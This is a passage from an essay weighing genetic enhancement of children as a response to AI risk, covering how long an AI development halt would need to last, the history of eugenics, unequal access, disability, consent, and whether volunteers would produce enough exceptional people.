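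Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, the fund doesn't assume a halt in its case for the round. It hopes enhancement will let humans "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". But children take 15 to 20 years to grow up, and AI systems improve every few months. Without a halt, or a method that works on adults, people could not keep pace for long.

Benson-Tilsen is one of the round's Recommenders, who assess applications but do not have the final say. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he says he wants methods strong enough to make people "geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose" and is much less interested in projects that offer a small gain. He would also support work on preventing misuse and on whether enhancement lowers the risk from AI. He thinks a project that neglected the ethical questions would wrong society and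 probably fail.

Private investors have other aims. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) reports that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who are heavily invested in AI, also back companies that hope to optimise children genetically. The article accuses such investors of funding a rescue from a danger they are helping to create. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the order, enhancement funded without a halt will come too late.

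### How long a halt must hold

A child born in 2030 will be ten in 2040, when the AI Futures Project's recommended delay would end. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years before an enhanced person contributes, and points out that von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20. The table adds ten years of alignment research, which is near the low end of "years or decades".

| First children born | They begin to contribute | Ten years of research done | Halt needed if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 | Halt needed if it would otherwise arrive in 2050 |
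|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2045–2050 | 2055–2060 | 25–30 years | 5–10 years |
| 2037 | 2052–2057 | 2062–2067 | 32–37 years | 12–17 years |
| 2047 | 2062–2067 | 2072–2077 | 42–47 years | 22–27 years |

The best method available for children born in 2030 will almost certainly be something like today's embryo screening, so they are unlikely to surpass Einstein. In the second row, a much stronger method is ready in 2036, which would be fast. In the third, it is ready ten years later. Benson-Tilsen hopes strong enhancement will take 40 years, or until about 2066.

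AI forecasts differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody delays it. Children born that year would still be newborns. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen puts the odds of AGI turning on humanity by 2050 at around 20%. He expects any AGI to kill everyone, so he presumably puts the odds of someone building one by then at about the same. That would give children born in 2030 about an 80% chance of having time to grow up, even without a halt to AI development.

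A halt of 35 years would be long for an arms-control agreement. The US–Soviet treaties on missile defence and medium-range missiles each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew. A halt has an even chance of lasting 35 years if its chance of collapsing in any one year is about 2%, and a 90% chance if that yearly figure is about 0.3%. Background risk adds about 3% over the same period at the rate implied by Ord's estimates, so collapse is probably the greater danger.

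Unenhanced researchers would also work on alignment during those years. If the launch risk starts at 20% and they cut it by 5% of its current value each year, it falls to 3.3% after 35 years, so enhancement could remove at most another 3.3 percentage points. If they make no progress, the risk is still 20%, or nearly 100% on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and enhancement might remove most of it. The case for the strategy therefore depends less on the dangers of AI than on whether today's people could solve alignment in several decades.

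### Three replies about timing

A method that worked on adults would shorten the halt by 15 to 20 years and let people decide for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that biotechnology researchers have told them about promising approaches, without giving details, but Benson-Tilsen is more doubtful.

His main reason is the shortage of evidence. Researchers can compare the genes and test scores of people who already exist, but they have no such data for a drug that loosens connections in an adult brain. They would have to try the drug and hope that it didn't damage someone's mind. Tests on chimpanzees might show that they had become better at fishing for termites, but that would be little evidence about the drug's effect on solving hard problems in mathematics. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the methods using a table that Benson-Tilsen labels "made-up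 numbers".

Another reply is that AI may take longer than many people expect. Benson-Tilsen argues in his forum post that nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. Enhancement research can be worth funding even if it will probably come too late. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI leaves enough time, and that enhancement would then cut existential risk by five percentage points. The research would lower total risk by 1.5 points on average. This is a good reason to fund some of it, but not to rely on enhancement and neglect the 70% chance that AI arrives too soon.

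Benson-Tilsen also hopes that the prospect of enhancement will weaken the motive to build AI long before any enhanced child grows up. A reader, David T, disagreed, arguing that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and much quicker to arrive than human geniuses. Benson-Tilsen replied that the prospect would matter most in a debate about a global ban. People would object that a ban gives up cures for cancer, and its advocates could point to enhancement as another way to get them.

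That reply might influence a legislature, but a cure that depends on children who are not yet born would not help a patient who is ill now. It would also be a weak argument to a government that wants AI for its armed forces. The reply would become much stronger once enhanced people were making discoveries, but by then the halt would have had to last for decades.

### Eugenics and coercion

Governments have tried to improve human intelligence before. From 1907, more than 30 American states passed laws allowing officials to sterilise people they considered unfit, often because a test or a doctor had labelled them "feeble-minded". Officials sterilised more than 60,000 people. In 1927 the Supreme Court approved the sterilisation of Carrie Buck, a young woman in Virginia, on the grounds that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient, though the daughter later made her school's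 honour roll. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law and later murdered large numbers of disabled people.

Benson-Tilsen contrasts his proposal with this history. He opposes any policy that pressures people to have children or not to have them, including through payments. Singapore adopted such policies in 1984, when it offered cash to poorer, less educated mothers who agreed to sterilisation and gave the children of graduate mothers priority for school places. Under his proposal, the state would not decide which traits are desirable or punish parents who decline to choose their children's traits.

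A reader called titotal replied that Benson-Tilsen would not be the one deciding how the technology is used once it exists. Voters would decide in a democracy, and a few powerful people would decide in a dictatorship. Zucco added that dictatorships might impose traits to become more competitive, and that democracies might then feel forced to follow.

Benson-Tilsen answers that dictatorships could already force couples to use IVF and test their embryos, and that, as far as he knows, they don't. He concedes that the temptation to do so would grow as the methods improved. He wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first, and suggests international rules such as a ban on forcing any personality trait on a population. He would also oppose research on a polygenic score for obedience. These are sensible precautions, but democracy alone is not much protection. The United States was a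 democracy when it sterilised Carrie Buck, and so was Sweden when it sterilised about 60,000 people, many of them under pressure.

The movement also has to decide whom to welcome. In June 2025 the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, brought about 100 people together in California. Several participants told Undark, for its article *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, that a blogger known for promoting race science attended. Benson-Tilsen could neither confirm nor deny this. His proposal concerns differences between individuals and doesn't depend on any claim about race. But a movement that says it rejects eugenics will find it harder to persuade people if promoters of race science come to its meetings.

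### Unequal access

Mother Jones reports that one company's embryo screening costs a few thousand dollars on top of IVF, which is itself too expensive for many couples. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that rich people would benefit first, but expects lab-grown eggs to make the technology cheaper than IVF is now. He considers wide access essential. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he warns that if only a few people have a powerful technology, they may use it to escape society's control. His hope for lower prices is reasonable, since many technologies have become cheap. But even if the technology were free, people without European ancestry would benefit less as long as polygenic scores predict less well for them.

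Titotal also feared new forms of discrimination. He expected that if Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others.

This is true only of small gains. If enhancement adds five IQ points, a randomly chosen unenhanced person still outscores a randomly chosen enhanced person about 41% of the time. If it adds 50 points, that happens less than 1% of the time. Benson-Tilsen wants the strong methods, which would create an obvious division.

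Parents may also have less free choice than defenders of embryo screening describe. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. If most applicants to a selective university have gained ten IQ points, parents who refuse screening put their child at a disadvantage, and if everyone gains ten points, the university still has the same number of places. Higher intelligence can also bring benefits that don't depend on outcompeting others, such as better vaccines, but parents would still face this pressure.

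### Disability

The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that selecting against a disability treats one trait as if it were the whole person. Critics call this the *expressivist objection*, because it concerns what the choice expresses about living disabled people. Many disability advocates add that much of the harm of disability comes from inaccessible buildings, bad schools and prejudice, which society could change without selecting anyone.

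Defenders reply that parents can want to spare a child an illness without thinking less of people who have it, just as a pregnant woman can take folic acid to prevent spina bifida and still respect people with the condition. This reply is convincing for painful and fatal diseases. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes couples whose families have suffered from deadly inherited disorders for generations. They donated embryos to the company Origin Genomics, hoping gene editing might one day give them healthy children.

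Intelligence is a harder case, because a low IQ is not painful in itself. If low intelligence endangers humanity, people with intellectual disabilities may come to look like part of the danger, although they don't build bombs or engineer viruses. Voluntary choices can also reduce the number of people born with a condition. Denmark offers prenatal screening to every pregnant woman without compelling anyone, and about 95% of women who receive a diagnosis of Down's syndrome end the pregnancy. People with a rare condition may reasonably fear that schools and doctors will have less to offer them as their numbers fall. Benson-Tilsen says that disability groups should have an equal seat when society decides how to use reprogenetics, but this leaves open what would happen if those groups said no.

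### Children who cannot consent

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that choosing a child's genes changes the relationship between parent and child, even though no child consents to being born or to the genes they inherit. People can reject the values their parents taught them, but not the genes their parents chose, and he feared that they might no longer see their lives as their own.

The objection applies differently to selection and editing. If parents select a different embryo, they have a different child, who cannot complain that they would have been better off without selection, because without it they would not have existed. Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous. An edited embryo might have become the same child without the edits, so the child could later say that the editing harmed them.

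Zucco worried that children would blame their parents for traits that people now attribute to chance, and that those whose parents had refused enhancement would be especially resentful. Benson-Tilsen thought this was probably true on the whole, but would accept that drawback for his own future children. He added that the same objection would apply to any new advantage parents could give their children.

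Safety is a more serious difficulty. A genome meant to raise IQ by 50 points would contain a combination of genetic variants that no living person has, and the first children born with it would be test subjects. Animal studies could reveal some physical defects, but nobody could know how the children would think and feel until they grew up. According to Undark, national academies and professional organisations have largely concluded in their reports that embryo editing is still too immature to use, even against disease.

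The existential argument also places an expectation on the child. A child conceived to save humanity from AI would grow up under a much heavier expectation than one whose parents hope they will become a doctor. Benson-Tilsen says the children "can and should do what they want". This is morally right, but it means that nobody can count on them to work on alignment.

### Claims of genetic decline

An older argument for genetic intervention is that educated people have fewer children, so the genes associated with intelligence are becoming rarer. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, used this argument to defend the 1984 policy. Bostrom included it in his 2002 list of possible existential risks, but thought human evolution was too slow for this to matter before new technology made it irrelevant.

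The best evidence suggests that any such effect is very small. In 2017 Augustine Kong and his colleagues examined the DNA of about 130,000 Icelanders and found a slow decline in variants associated with education. Their highest estimate was a loss of about 0.3 IQ points a decade. Better schooling, health and other conditions raised average scores about ten times as fast as that, a rise known as the Flynn effect.

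Intelligence test scores have recently fallen in some countries, including Norway, and some writers have blamed genes. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers and found that scores rose and later fell within families. Differences between families with many children and families with few cannot explain a change between brothers. Genetic decline is therefore a poor reason to hurry, and the case for the enhancement-first strategy doesn't depend on it.

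### What an emergency might be used to justify

Each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Someone who compared only the numbers could conclude that a government should force a million women to carry selected embryos if this lowered the risk by a tenth of a point. Hardly any supporter of enhancement would accept this, but the existential argument alone does not rule it out.

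The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the nation could ask its best citizens to die in war, so it could demand a smaller sacrifice from people who weakened it. He believed there was an emergency, but he was wrong about that and about Carrie Buck.

Benson-Tilsen recognises the danger and proposes a "motivational firewall". Existential risk is his private reason for working on reprogenetics, but he does not want anyone to use a supposed benefit to humanity as a reason to pressure parents. He tries to show that the technology would be good for families even if AI posed no threat. This demanding but useful standard would permit screening for serious diseases and forbid compulsory selection, whatever the estimated risk of extinction.

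The firewall applies only to people who accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people must weigh the ethical problems of enhancement against letting superintelligence kill everyone, if nothing else looks as promising. Their plan makes this comparison less urgent because it begins with a halt. While the halt holds, there is time to test methods properly and get consent. If it began to fail, the pressure to skip these steps would return, and a government might demand quick results from a technology that takes 20 years to produce them.

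### Whether volunteers would be enough

Compulsion would be tempting only if voluntary use produced too few exceptional people. Undark reports that IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, or about 96,000 children. The table shows how many people each programme would produce from one year's births, assuming that parents have average IQs and that scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes. Benson-Tilsen's overview of methods sets a goal of seven standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 205.

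| Programme | People above 160 | People above 205 |
|---|---|---|
| 96,000 IVF births, no gain | 3 | practically none |
| 96,000 IVF births, 5-point gain | 12 | practically none |
| All 3.6 million American births, 5-point gain | 440 | practically none |
| 1,000 volunteers' children, 50-point gain | 250 | one every eight years |
| 96,000 IVF births, 50-point gain | 24,000 | 12 |

With today's methods, volunteers would add about nine people a year with IQs above 160. If one in 100 of them chose alignment, the field would gain one researcher every 11 years. Forcing every American couple to take part would add hundreds of people above 160, but almost none above 205. Even if every baby in the world gained five IQ points, humanity would produce a person above 205 only about once in 600 years.

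If a method could raise IQ by 50 points, compulsion would be unnecessary. A thousand willing families a year would produce 250 people with IQs above 160, more than half as many as a compulsory programme of weak enhancement for the whole country. Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 30% of the public supports using reprogenetics to increase intelligence, so finding a thousand families should be possible if the method were safe and legal.

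Enhancing the children of a thousand families would be enough for the risk argument, but it would not meet the demand for open access. The families would probably be rich or unusually committed to the cause, and their children would be a tiny group far more able than everyone else. Offering the method to everyone would be fairer and would give the majority a better chance of keeping that group in check, but it would take longer, so the halt would have to last longer too.
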